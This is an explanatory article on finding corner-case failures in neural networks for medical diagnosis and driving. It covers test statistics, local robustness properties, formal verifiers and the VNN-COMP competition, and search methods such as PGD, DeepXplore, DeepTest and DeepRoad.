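# Verifying neural networks to find corner-case failures in medical diagnosis and driving

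## What is a corner case, and why does ordinary testing miss it?

A deep neural network is a program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Hospitals use such networks to read scans, and carmakers use them to recognise signs, lanes and pedestrians in camera images. Developers usually judge a network by its accuracy on a test set, which consists of examples kept out of training. A network can score very well and still fail on rare inputs, which engineers call corner cases. Falsification methods search systematically for inputs on which the network fails, and formal verification methods try to prove mathematically that a stated set of inputs contains no failures.

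### The network as a function

A trained network is a mathematical function that takes a list of numbers and returns another list. For a chest X-ray, the input is the brightness of every pixel, and the output is a score for each possible finding. The finding with the highest score is the network's answer. A driving network may take camera pixels, or readings of distance and speed, and return a score for each type of road sign or a single number such as a steering angle.

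The calculation runs through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies a simple function to each sum. One of the most common functions is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(a) = max(0, a). Training adjusts the weights and constants until the outputs fit the training examples well. The weights and constants normally stay fixed after training.

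Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, give an example small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two layers of two ReLU units, and two output scores:

- z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂) and z₄ = ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂)
- y₁ = z₃ and y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

For the input (1, 0.5), the first layer gives 1.5 and 0.5. The second layer gives 3 and 0, because the sum for z₄ is −0.5 and the ReLU replaces negative sums with 0. The scores are 3 and −6, so the network chooses the first answer. If x₂ falls to 0, z₄ becomes positive and the scores change to 4 and −9. Networks for medical images or driving work the same way with thousands or millions of units, and nobody can tell from the weights which inputs will produce a wrong answer.

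### Corner cases in the clinic and on the road

A corner case is a rare input, or an unusual combination of conditions, on which a model that is accurate on average behaves wrongly. Suppose a hospital trains a network on images from two models of scanner, and a patient then arrives with a scan from a third. The anatomy and disease are ordinary, but the contrast and noise differ from everything in the training data, and the network misses a tumour that it would have found on a scan from a familiar machine. On the road, a branch might hide half of a stop sign. A human driver still recognises the sign from its colour and shape, but a network trained on clear views may mistake it for another sign.

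Research on medical imaging supports the scanner example. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) lists the scanner's maker, the settings used to turn raw measurements into an image, and each hospital's imaging protocol among the causes of lower accuracy at new sites. *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (2025) found that even the best programs for marking lesions in brain MRI did markedly worse on larger lesions when the images came from other scanners, although lesion size affected the results more than the scanner did.

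The scanner's effect is harder to isolate in heart ultrasound. *Domain Shift in Echocardiography* (2026) measured how well models outline a chamber of the heart, using the Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap with the reference outline to 1 for a perfect match. Models trained on one public dataset scored 0.23 to 0.42 lower on others. Matching the scanner's vendor did not consistently help, and the paper suggests that imaging practice, export settings, annotation habits and the mix of patients may also contribute. Pathology laboratories can isolate the scanner's effect by scanning the same specimen on several machines. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) compared six scanners this way and found that agreement between them improved as the training included more scanner types, levelling off at five. The scanner alone can therefore change a model's output, but hospitals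 rarely differ only in their scanners, so a tester who varies only the scanner may miss the difference that causes a failure.

Researchers on automated driving disagree about what counts as a corner case. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024), a survey, describes a proposal to reserve "edge case" for one parameter at its limit and "corner case" for a rare combination of individually normal parameters, but notes that the two terms are often used interchangeably. Other researchers sort corner cases into levels: overexposed pixels, a change of weather or location, an unfamiliar object, a familiar object in a strange place, and a dangerous sequence of events. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object that such lists ignore what the training data contain. One list counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, although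 some cars on sale can drive themselves only in traffic jams. The paper proposes defining a corner case as an observation whose probability under the training data is close to zero.

That definition is measurable, and it leads to methods that flag unfamiliar images while the car is driving. But Schmidt and colleagues accept that, under this definition, fog stops being a corner case once developers add foggy images to the training data, even if the network still mishandles fog. For verification, the definition has to include the wrong output, because a verifier checks the network's output.

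### What a clean test result establishes

Suppose a network gives a wrong answer on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet in use, and testers draw n inputs independently from that same population. The chance that all n come out right is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large this chance is tiny, so a clean result counts against a large p. By convention statisticians draw the line at 5%, and the largest failure rate still compatible with a clean test then solves

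(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

If a network makes no errors on 10,000 test images, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service that reads 100,000 scans a year could have 30 failures a year. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes 3 million images without an error, and an expert has to label each one. A network that fails once in 100,000 inputs has about a 90% chance of passing a test of 10,000 without a mistake.

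Medicine has used this arithmetic for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) advised surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications to give 3/n as the maximum risk whenever n is above 30. Drug safety specialists apply the same rule to side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex.

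Corner cases go unnoticed in small subgroups of the test data. If 50 of the 10,000 test images came from the unusual scanner and the network read all 50 correctly, the limit on the error rate for that scanner is 3/50, or 6%. The figure of 3 in 10,000 applies to the whole mix of images, so a clinic that owns only the unusual scanner cannot rely on it.

Most networks make some errors on their test sets, and those errors give a good estimate of how often common failures occur. They give almost no information about a condition that appears in the test set once or never. Pei, Wang and colleagues add, in *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning*, that the usual remedy from software engineering does not work for neural networks. Testers of conventional programs check that their tests have executed every statement in the code, since a branch that never runs may hide a fault. In a neural network,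 any single image executes every statement, so this measure reaches 100% after one test.

### The same calculation in road miles

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles autonomous cars would have to drive without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. If R is the probability of driving one mile without a fatality, then n miles without one give a confidence of C = 1 − Rⁿ. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. At that rate, 95% confidence requires 275 million miles, the same answer as setting 3/n equal to the death rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

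This is a lower bound because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. Kalra and Paddock calculate that to estimate a fatality rate of that size to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until 96 deaths had occurred. That would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

Fleets have since reached the scale of the smaller figure. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It still does not report deaths as a separate category because it considers the mileage too low for a statistically significant comparison. The zero-failure formula also does not apply directly to this total, because a Waymo car has been involved in a fatal crash. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, on the news site Tucson.com, describes a federal report of a motorcyclist who ran into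 the back of a Waymo car in September 2025 and died after another car hit him. The mileage is large enough to compare rates of more common harms. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a few million miles would be enough to demonstrate acceptable injury and crash rates only if the cars had no such crashes. For cars that crash or injure people about as often as human drivers do, they estimated that it would take tens or hundreds of millions of miles, depending on the precision required, and Waymo's total is now in that range.

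Waymo's total also pools miles from several releases of its software and hardware. This is reasonable, because splitting the miles would weaken the statistics, but the formula treats every mile as a trial of one unchanging system. A network with new weights is a different function, so the old miles count toward its record only if there is some argument that they carry over.

### When the test data do not resemble use

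Both calculations assume that testers sample inputs from the conditions of use, each independently of the others. Ten thousand video frames from one afternoon's drive amount to far fewer than 10,000 independent tests, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. The same is true of dozens of slices from one patient's scan.

Making test data resemble the conditions of use is harder than keeping it independent of the training data. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and covers cities with no appreciable snowfall, so its crash rates give no direct evidence about driving in snow, however many miles it includes. *A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving* (Wäschle, Thaler and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier analysis of the car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262. That analysis lists the incompleteness of training sets, which it considers true by definition, as an open problem.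 Test sets usually come from the same collection effort and have the same gaps. In medicine, a mismatch can go undetected because many public datasets do not record which scanner produced an image, as *Domain Shift in Echocardiography* points out. A hospital then cannot check whether its own scanner was among those used.

### Failures close to ordinary inputs

Failures can occur close to familiar inputs, so a network that reads a clear photograph correctly may misread a very similar one. Such failures can be caused by adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network's answer changes. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard picture of a red traffic light in which turning a single pixel green changed the network's answer from red to green. They also cite a physical case in which cars misread a road sign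 after someone had altered the digit 3 on it.

How much such examples matter for safety is debatable. Kwiatkowska and Zhang concede that the one-pixel case is arguably artificial, and it doesn't show how often a car will mistake a red light in traffic. It does show that a correct answer on one image doesn't guarantee correct answers on nearly identical images. Testers can't try all of those images. A 28-by-28 picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels. Even if each pixel could only keep its value or rise by one brightness step, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ possible pictures, a number with 237 digits.

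Methods that produce adversarial examples also miss corner cases. Pei and colleagues observe that these methods search for the easiest failure under minimal noise rather than for every failure, and do not cover realistic changes such as different lighting.

### From testing to proof

Falsification and formal verification both start from a property, a precise statement that the network's output meets a given condition for every input in a given region. For the stop sign, the region could be all images that differ from one photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel, and the condition could be that "stop" receives the highest score. A counterexample is an input in the region whose output doesn't meet the condition.

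Falsification runs the network on inputs from the region and uses the results to guide the search towards a failure. A counterexample proves that the network can fail there, since anyone can run the network on it and confirm the wrong answer. If the search finds no counterexample, the region may still contain one.

Formal verification works on the weights themselves and reasons about all the inputs in the region together. The small network above shows how this is possible. A ReLU never returns a negative number, so z₃ and z₄ are never negative. Then y₁, which equals z₃, is at least zero, and y₂, which equals −2z₃ − z₄, is at most zero. The second score therefore never exceeds the first, for any of the infinitely many inputs, and the argument did not require running the network once. (Engineers also use "verification" more broadly: in the standards that Wäschle and colleagues cite, it means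 confirming by objective evidence that a product meets its requirements, and that evidence need not be a proof.)

A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. It returns "holds" if it proves the property, "violated" with a counterexample if it finds one, and "unknown" if it can do neither, perhaps because its approximations were too coarse or it ran out of time.

A verifier is sound if it never answers "holds" when the property is false. Soundness alone doesn't make a verifier useful, since a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it would always answer "holds" or "violated". That may take too long in practice, and a complete verifier that stops at a time limit returns "unknown". Kwiatkowska and Zhang say that incomplete methods handle large networks better because they approximate instead of calculating exactly. Because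 certification takes a lot of computation, Kwiatkowska and Zhang recommend it mainly where safety or security is critical.

If a sound verifier reports that a property holds in a region, no input in that region violates it, whereas n tests without a failure still leave a possible failure rate of up to about 3/n. The verifier's result does not cover inputs outside the region. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that their own tools, like all others they know of, check properties around individual inputs, and that extending the results to other inputs depends on the hope that what holds for a representative dataset will generalise.

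## How is a safety requirement turned into a property a program can check?

A verifier cannot check the safety requirement "the car must recognise stop signs" because it does not specify which combinations of pixel values count as pictures of a stop sign. An engineer first has to turn it into a property by choosing an input region and an output condition, which Kwiatkowska and Zhang call the precondition and the postcondition.

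Urban and Miné (2021) explain in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* that a conventional program's language already implies some properties to check, such as the absence of run-time errors like reading beyond the end of an array. The analyser Astrée checks aircraft software for these errors in programs of a few million lines. A neural network can run without any such error and still classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, so the properties to check have to come from its task.

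### Local robustness

The most common property is local robustness. An engineer takes one image x₀ whose correct class c is known and requires the network to answer c for every image that is nearly the same:

for all x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε: f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every class j ≠ c.

Here f_j(x) is the network's score for class j, and ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest difference between the two images in any single pixel value. The region contains every image whose pixel values each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε. Papers often give ε as a multiple of 1/255, because ordinary image files store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255. The region is a box with one dimension per pixel value, but researchers usually call it a ball, the mathematical word for all points within a fixed distance of a centre.

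We can apply the formula to the two-input network from the previous section. Around the input (1, 0.5) with ε = 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. Their sum is at least 1.3, so z₁ and z₃ are also at least 1.3. The first score is then at least 1.3 and the second at most −2.6, so local robustness holds. At the input (−1, 0), however, every ReLU returns zero and the two scores tie. The second score still doesn't exceed the first, as proved earlier, but local robustness fails because it requires the first score to be strictly higher.

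The source of the label c also matters. One definition in Postovan and Erașcu (2023), *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks*, requires only that the network give x the same label as x₀. A network that mistakes a tumour for healthy tissue throughout the region would satisfy that definition, but it would fail one that sets c to the true label.

Kwiatkowska and Zhang use the term "maximal safe radius" for the largest ε at which the network's answer stays the same. If there is a proof of robustness at 2/255 and a counterexample at 5/255, the radius is at least 2/255 but smaller than 5/255. For any fixed ε above zero, every useful classifier has some inputs whose radius is smaller than ε. If a picture of a stop sign changes gradually into a picture of a speed-limit sign, the answer has to switch at some point, and local robustness fails for the pictures just before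 and after the switch.

### Writing the query as a search for a violation

Developers of verifiers have compared their programs every year since 2020 at a competition called VNN-COMP. Each network comes in a file in the ONNX exchange format, and each property in a VNN-LIB file, which describes what would count as a counterexample to the property. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a verifier proves the property by showing that no input fits this description, and refutes it by producing an input that does.

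Postovan and Erașcu give an example for a network that sorts German road signs into 43 classes. The image has 30 by 30 pixels in three colours, which makes 2,700 input values, named X_0 to X_2699. The scores are Y_0 to Y_42, the correct class is number 38, and ε is 10 brightness steps. The last input value in the original image is 24, so it may range from 14 to 34. Shortened, the file reads:

```
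(assert (>= X_2699 14.0))
(assert (<= X_2699 34.0))
(assert (or (>= Y_0 Y_38) (>= Y_1 Y_38) ... (>= Y_42 Y_38)))
```

Each of the other 2,699 input values also has a pair of limits, and the "or" covers the 42 wrong classes. Class 38 must score higher than all 42 for the property to hold, so a tie with even one of them is a violation. If the engineer wrote "and" by mistake, the verifier would look for an image on which every wrong class ties or outscores class 38. It would probably find none and report "holds". That result would be correct for the query as written but nearly useless, because a single wrong class could still outscore class 38.

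Each file covers one image at one value of ε, so Postovan and Erașcu needed 45 files to test three networks on three images each at five values of ε. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) lists the lack of a connection to datasets as one weakness of verifiers' query languages.

The first version of VNN-LIB had more serious problems. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) notes that its designers had local robustness in mind, and a query could refer to only one network with one input and one output. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) adds that the format had no exact definition of what a query meant and no formal grammar, so different verifiers accepted incompatible variants. Engineers who needed to reason about two networks had to merge them into one file first, so the file they verified differed from the ones running in the product.

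The format's developers announced version 2.0 on the mailing list *vnn-list* in December 2025. A query can now cover several networks, several copies of one network, or an image together with its accompanying data. It can also compare a network with a retrained version of itself. The engineer must state the network's number type. If the engineer chooses "real", the verifier can treat the arithmetic as exact even though the device will round its results. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that a proof obtained this way may be unsound. Every benchmark in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 came with a version 2.0 file.

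### Regions for brightness, rotation and camera movement

A box lets every pixel change independently, whereas most real changes affect many pixels together. A simple model of a lighting change adds the same amount b to every pixel, so x = x₀ + b, with b between, for example, −30 and 30 steps. This region has one free number, however many pixels the image has. A box of 30 steps would contain the same images plus a vast number of noisy ones, and a network might fail on the noise while handling every change of brightness correctly. Smooth changes of brightness across an image, such as the bias fields in MRI scans, take a few more numbers to describe.

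Rotation is harder to describe because each new pixel is a blend of several old ones, and the blend changes nonlinearly with the rotation angle θ. One solution is to compute the lowest and highest value each pixel takes over the range of angles and give the verifier the box these bounds define.

The MetaRoom benchmark in VNN-COMP uses such boxes to represent the effect of camera movement. Its networks, intended for robots, sort views of indoor objects into 20 classes. The benchmark's designers projected a dense three-dimensional map of points onto the camera's image plane, moved the camera slightly, and recorded limits for each of the 5,376 pixel values. The camera either moves along one axis or turns about another, so a single number describes its actual movement.

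If the limits are right, the box contains every view the camera has during the movement, so a proof for the box covers the movement too. The box also contains images that no camera position can produce, in which one pixel has its value from the start of the movement and its neighbour has its value from the end. A counterexample may be one of these impossible images.

The camera movements in MetaRoom are tiny. Ladner and colleagues give 0.00001 metres (a hundredth of a millimetre) and 0.00025 degrees as examples. A robot crossing a room moves its camera much further than that between frames, so a proof for such a small region is very little evidence that the network copes with ordinary motion. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) cites another approach to camera movement, smoothing, which combines a network's answers over many randomly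 altered copies of the input. Smoothing gives probabilistic guarantees, however.

### Regions drawn by a generator

Nobody has a short formula for how fog or snow changes a photograph. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, learn the change from data instead. They train a second network, a generator G, on examples of the change. The generator takes an original image and a short list of numbers, called latent values, and returns an altered image. Different latent values give, for example, different amounts of fog. The region around x₀ is then

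S(x₀) = { G(x₀, μ(x₀) + zσ(x₀)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ }.

Two further networks supply μ(x₀), the typical latent values for this image, and σ(x₀), their usual spread. The list z measures how far the latent values depart from typical, and δ limits its size. To verify a classifier, Wu and colleagues connect the generator's output to the classifier's input and treat the pair as one network that takes z as input. The region is again a simple ball, now of latent values instead of pixels.

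The "dist-shift" benchmark in VNN-COMP uses this design. A generator slants a handwritten digit, and a classifier has to recognise the digit at every slant the region allows. The joined network has 792 inputs, made up of the digit's 784 pixels, which stay fixed, and eight others.

Wu and colleagues tested several kinds of change on the first 100 images that a classifier labelled correctly. The table gives the number of images for which they proved the property within 20 minutes each.

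| Change | Images | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Handwritten digits | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Rotation | Handwritten digits | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Shear (slant) | Handwritten digits | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Brightness | Small colour photographs | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| Fog | Small colour photographs | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The remaining images include those on which the verifier timed out, so 4 proofs out of 100 do not mean 96 failures. Comparisons between rows are also rough because the formula multiplies z by σ(x₀), so the same δ can mean a large change under one generator and a small one under another.

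Another of their experiments shows that proofs over such a region can reveal a difference between classifiers that testing samples from it would miss. Two classifiers trained by different methods scored almost the same on slanted digits from the generator, 78.7% and 79.5%. But at δ = 0.1, Wu and colleagues could prove robustness for 37.0% of the test images with the first classifier and 73.8% with the second.

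A proof of this kind covers the generator's images, and real foggy photographs may differ from them. Wu and colleagues cite a theorem that limits this difference. If the generator was trained well enough, then for most real pairs of clear and altered images, some small z generates an image within a distance β of the real altered image. But the classifier might still change its answer within that distance, and Wu and colleagues concede that the theorem's assumptions may not hold in practice. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the limitation and recommends that people inspect both the generator's images and the counterexamples.

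Inspecting counterexamples reveals only some of the generator's faults. If the verifier returns an image that looks nothing like fog, an engineer can see that the generator is at fault and retrain it. But if the generator cannot produce images of dense fog, the proof may be easier to complete, and the verifier's output will not show that dense fog was missing.

### Output conditions for other tasks

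For a classifier, the property can be that the correct class has the highest score. For a network that returns a single number f(x), such as a steering angle, the property instead uses a tolerance τ and requires that |f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ τ for every x in the region. An output above f(x₀) + τ or below f(x₀) − τ violates it. In VNN-COMP, a benchmark from Collins Aerospace applies this kind of property to a network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. Its queries let between 2 and 16 readings vary by 5% to 40%.

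Object detectors return many candidate boxes. The detector in the competition's YOLO benchmark divides a 52-by-52-pixel image into a grid of 169 cells and proposes five boxes per cell, for a total of 845. The property holds if, for every allowed change to the image, at least one box still identifies the object with a confidence above a set threshold. The property does not limit false detections, so a detector could satisfy it and still report a pedestrian on an empty road.

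A segmentation network labels every pixel, for instance to outline a tumour. NNV, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, is one tool that can analyse such networks. A verifier can check each pixel separately and report the share whose label cannot change for any input in the region. This share can hide the failure that matters most. If a tumour covers 1% of a scan, the verifier could report 99% after proving the property for every healthy pixel and no tumour pixels.

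Monotonicity is a condition on two inputs. If one input is larger than the other, its output must be at least as large. For example, a carmaker might require that a shorter distance to the car ahead never leads to weaker braking. The verifier has to check two copies of the same network together, which version 2.0 of VNN-LIB allows directly. Roy and colleagues expect this to be much faster than merging the copies by hand, because the verifier can reuse results from one copy for the other.

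Engineers can also write rules over physical quantities, without starting from a recorded example. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, take five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft. A property for these networks can cover, for example, every approach within certain limits of distance and speed. The Collins Aerospace benchmark includes similar rules, which require the estimated life to lie in a given range when the sensor readings lie in given ranges.

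A benchmark for electricity grids takes its output conditions from physics. The network predicts settings for the grid, and the power entering each junction has to balance the power leaving it. Power lines, generators and voltages also have to stay within their limits. The network's predictions rarely satisfy the balance equations exactly, so the property allows a stated amount of error. The first version of VNN-LIB could not express the sines and cosines in some of the equations, so the benchmark's designers built the equations into the network file. They admit that the input changes they allow do not exactly follow physical laws.

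### The requirement that nobody can write down

A complete requirement for a cancer detector would begin "for every image that shows a tumour", but nobody can write a formula for that set of images, or for the set of images that contain a pedestrian. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) remarks that anyone who could specify correct behaviour this way would probably not need a neural network, since a conventional program could apply the specification directly. Kwiatkowska and Zhang also describe traffic-sign recognition as hard both to specify and to solve.

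Local robustness avoids the problem by taking an expert's label for one image and assuming that it stays correct for all nearby images. That assumption can fail. Suppose a faint lesion is 6 brightness steps brighter than the tissue around it. If ε is 3 steps, the lesion can darken by 3 while the tissue brightens by 3, which makes the lesion disappear. A network that still reported a tumour in that image would satisfy the property but give a wrong answer. The engineer has to choose an ε small enough for the label to stay correct, and this ε may be very small for faint findings.

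Critics object that researchers verify balls of pixel changes because these are easy to write down and compute with. Wu and colleagues accept that such regions make sense against deliberate attacks, but point out that changes in the weather matter more in many applications. A ball of 3 brightness steps around a photograph taken at noon does not contain the same street at dusk. Critics are right that these proofs leave out such changes, and the objection applies to most of the field, since local robustness remains its standard property. *The CAISAR Platform* gives the main reason, which is that local robustness remains well defined when a full specification is impractical or impossible. A ball also has an advantage over more realistic regions, because it includes every change up to its size, even from causes that nobody anticipated.

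Learned regions and physical rules come closer to the original requirement. A generator can represent large changes such as fog, but the proof then depends on how well the generator learned them. A physical rule can often be copied almost word for word from the requirement, but it needs inputs that are physical quantities. For example, "Brake if a pedestrian is within 20 metres" refers to a distance, but a camera network receives only pixels.

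An engineer can define a camera network's inputs in physical terms by putting an image generator in front of it. A VNN-COMP benchmark does this for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two latent values that represent changes in the surroundings, and it produces the camera image that the steering network uses. The engineer can then state the input region in metres and degrees, and the query checks that the steering command stays within a set margin of a simple formula based on the aircraft's position and heading. The two latent values have to represent every other change in the taxiway's appearance, such as rain or worn paint, and the proof does not cover any view that the generator cannot produce.

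## How can a search find corner cases without proving anything?

Once an engineer has written down a property, falsification, the search for a counterexample, is the quickest way to learn something about the network. A network that is accurate on average is correct almost everywhere in a typical region, so random trials seldom find a counterexample and the search needs guidance.

### Following the gradient

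The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), in a form Madry and colleagues published in 2018. Suppose the property is local robustness around an image x₀ whose correct class is c. The search looks for a nearby point x where the correct class's lead over a wrong class j, m(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x), is zero or less.

The gradient ∇m(x) is a list with one number per pixel, which gives the rate at which the lead grows as that pixel gets brighter. Software computes it with the same backward pass through the layers that it uses in training. Training keeps the image fixed and adjusts the weights, whereas the search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. Each step moves every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that reduces the lead:

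xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ − α · sign(∇m(xₜ)) )

If a pixel has moved more than ε from its value in x₀, the clip function returns it to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection in the method's name, and it keeps the search inside the region. (Many programs increase the training loss instead, which rises as the lead falls.)

On the two-input network from the first section, the search finds a violation in two steps. It starts at (0.2, 0.1) with ε = 0.3 and α = 0.2. The scores are 0.6 and −1.2, so the lead is 1.8. The gradient is (12, −6), so the search lowers x₁ and raises x₂, which gives (0, 0.3) and a lead of 0.9. One ReLU switches off there, and the gradient becomes (3, 3), so the search lowers both inputs, to (−0.2, 0.1). But x₁ may not fall below −0.1, so the clip function moves the point to (−0.1, 0.1). Every ReLU returns zero at that point and the two scores tie, which violates local robustness.

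A gradient describes the slope only at the current point, so the search can get stuck where every short step increases the lead, even though the lead is negative elsewhere in the region. Programs therefore repeat the search from many random starting points. Verifiers often run such a search before they attempt a proof, because a counterexample settles the question with little computation. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry described in Ladner and colleagues' report on VNN-COMP 2026, runs PGD, then tries one quick kind of proof, and returns "unknown" if neither succeeds. It finished ninth of 13 tools.

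### Models that check one another

PGD needs an expert to supply the correct label for each starting image. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) avoided the need for labels by comparing several models trained for the same task, a technique software engineers call differential testing. If two driving networks turn left at a bend and a third turns right, at least one of them is probably wrong.

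DeepXplore starts from an unlabelled image that all the models put in the same class c. It picks one model, j, at random and changes the image so that model j becomes less confident of c while the others stay confident. At the same time it tries to activate a neuron n that no earlier test has activated. Gradient ascent, which is gradient descent with the direction reversed, increases a sum of these goals:

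( Σ F_k(x)[c] over all k ≠ j ) − λ₁ · F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ · f_n(x)

F_k(x)[c] is the probability that model k assigns to class c for input x, and f_n(x) is the output of neuron n. The tester sets λ₁ and λ₂ to balance the three terms. The search from a given image ends when model j predicts a different class from the other models.

Without further limits, the search would often produce an image full of noise. Pei and colleagues therefore modified each gradient before using it. To imitate a change of lighting, they made every pixel brighter or darker by the same amount. They imitated an object covering part of the lens by changing only one small rectangle, and dirt by darkening only scattered patches.

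DeepXplore tested three models on each of five datasets, for a total of 15 models and 132,057 neurons. Each run started from 2,000 randomly chosen test inputs.

| Dataset | Inputs | Disagreements found, by model |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 1,073 / 1,968 / 827 |
| ImageNet | General photographs | 1,969 / 1,976 / 1,996 |
| Udacity | Road images | 1,720 / 1,866 / 1,930 |
| Contagio and VirusTotal | PDF files, some malicious | 1,103 / 789 / 1,253 |
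| Drebin | Android apps, some malicious | 2,000 / 2,000 / 2,000 |

On average, the search took about a second on a laptop to find a disagreement. In one case, a driving network correctly turned left on a road image but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. The three driving networks had mean squared errors below 0.001 on their test set, so their test results gave little indication of this failure.

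Differential testing cannot expose a mistake that all the models share. Pei and colleagues consider such mistakes unlikely in practice because developers mostly build and train their networks independently, but the three networks in their own driving experiment were variants of one Nvidia design, trained on the same recordings. If a condition is missing from those recordings, all three may fail on it in the same way. Disagreements are also harder to find when the models are very similar. DeepXplore found none within 1,000 steps when the training sets of two digit classifiers differed by one image out of 60,000, but needed 257 steps on average when they differed by 10,000 images.

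A disagreement also doesn't show which model is wrong. Pei and colleagues used the models' majority answer as the label for retraining. Adding 100 images labeled this way to the training data of three models that classify digits improved their accuracy by 1% to 3% more than adding 100 random or adversarial images.

### Changing the weather

A developer with only one model can use metamorphic testing as another substitute for labels. It checks a known relation between two runs of the same program. For example, someone who does not know the sine of 0.7 can still check that sin(−0.7) equals −sin(0.7). A radiology team could require that a slightly brighter copy of an X-ray produce the same finding, and a carmaker could require that rain leave the steering angle almost unchanged.

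Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, applied this idea to three networks that had finished second, third and sixth in a driving challenge run by the online school Udacity. The networks, called Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, predict a steering angle from camera images. DeepTest alters the images in nine ways, including changes of brightness, blurring, shifts, rotations, fog and rain. It also tries random pairs of changes, keeps a new image if it activates new neurons, and gives priority to the changes that succeeded. A network passes on altered image i if

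(θ̂ᵢ − θₜᵢ)² ≤ λ · MSE_orig

where θ̂ᵢ is the human label for the original image, θₜᵢ is the network's angle for the altered one, and MSE_orig is the network's mean squared error on unaltered images. A less accurate network therefore gets a wider tolerance. Tian and colleagues report most results for λ = 5. Chauffeur's mean squared error was 0.06, on a scale where 1 stands for 25 degrees, so it passed if it stayed within √0.3 ≈ 0.55 of the label, or about 14 degrees.

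Even with a tolerance that wide, DeepTest reported 6,339 failures: 4,448 in fog, 741 in rain, 820 from the search over combined changes and 330 from single changes such as blurring. Rambo in fog accounts for 4,112 of them. Raising λ from 5 to 10 cuts the fog failures to 2,801 and the rain failures to 63, so errors far outside the tolerance were much more common in fog than in rain.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, objected that DeepTest's weather looked artificial. Its fog resembled smoke mixed into a dimmed photograph, and its rain was a set of lines drawn over the picture, although real rain also wets the lens and blurs the view. They trained an image generator to turn fine-weather frames into snowy or rainy ones, using 1,000 frames from a YouTube video of heavy snow and 1,000 from one of hard rain. Their rule compares the network with itself instead of with a human label,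 and counts a failure when

|DNN(x) − DNN(τ(x))| > tolerance,

where τ(x) is the frame x with its weather changed. The table gives the number of failures for three Udacity networks.

| Network | Snow, 10° | Snow, 40° | Rain, 10° | Rain, 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

Autumn and Chauffeur had both ranked above Rwightman in the challenge, so the ranking on ordinary images was a poor guide to stability in bad weather. Strangely, Autumn's count for rain is the same at 10 and 40 degrees, so its answer moved by more than 40 degrees on all 5,279 of those frames. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn is unstable because, unlike Chauffeur, it has no memory of earlier frames. The generator may also be partly responsible. Autumn works from the apparent motion between frames, but DeepRoad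 alters each frame separately, so generated rain that flickers between frames could look like motion.

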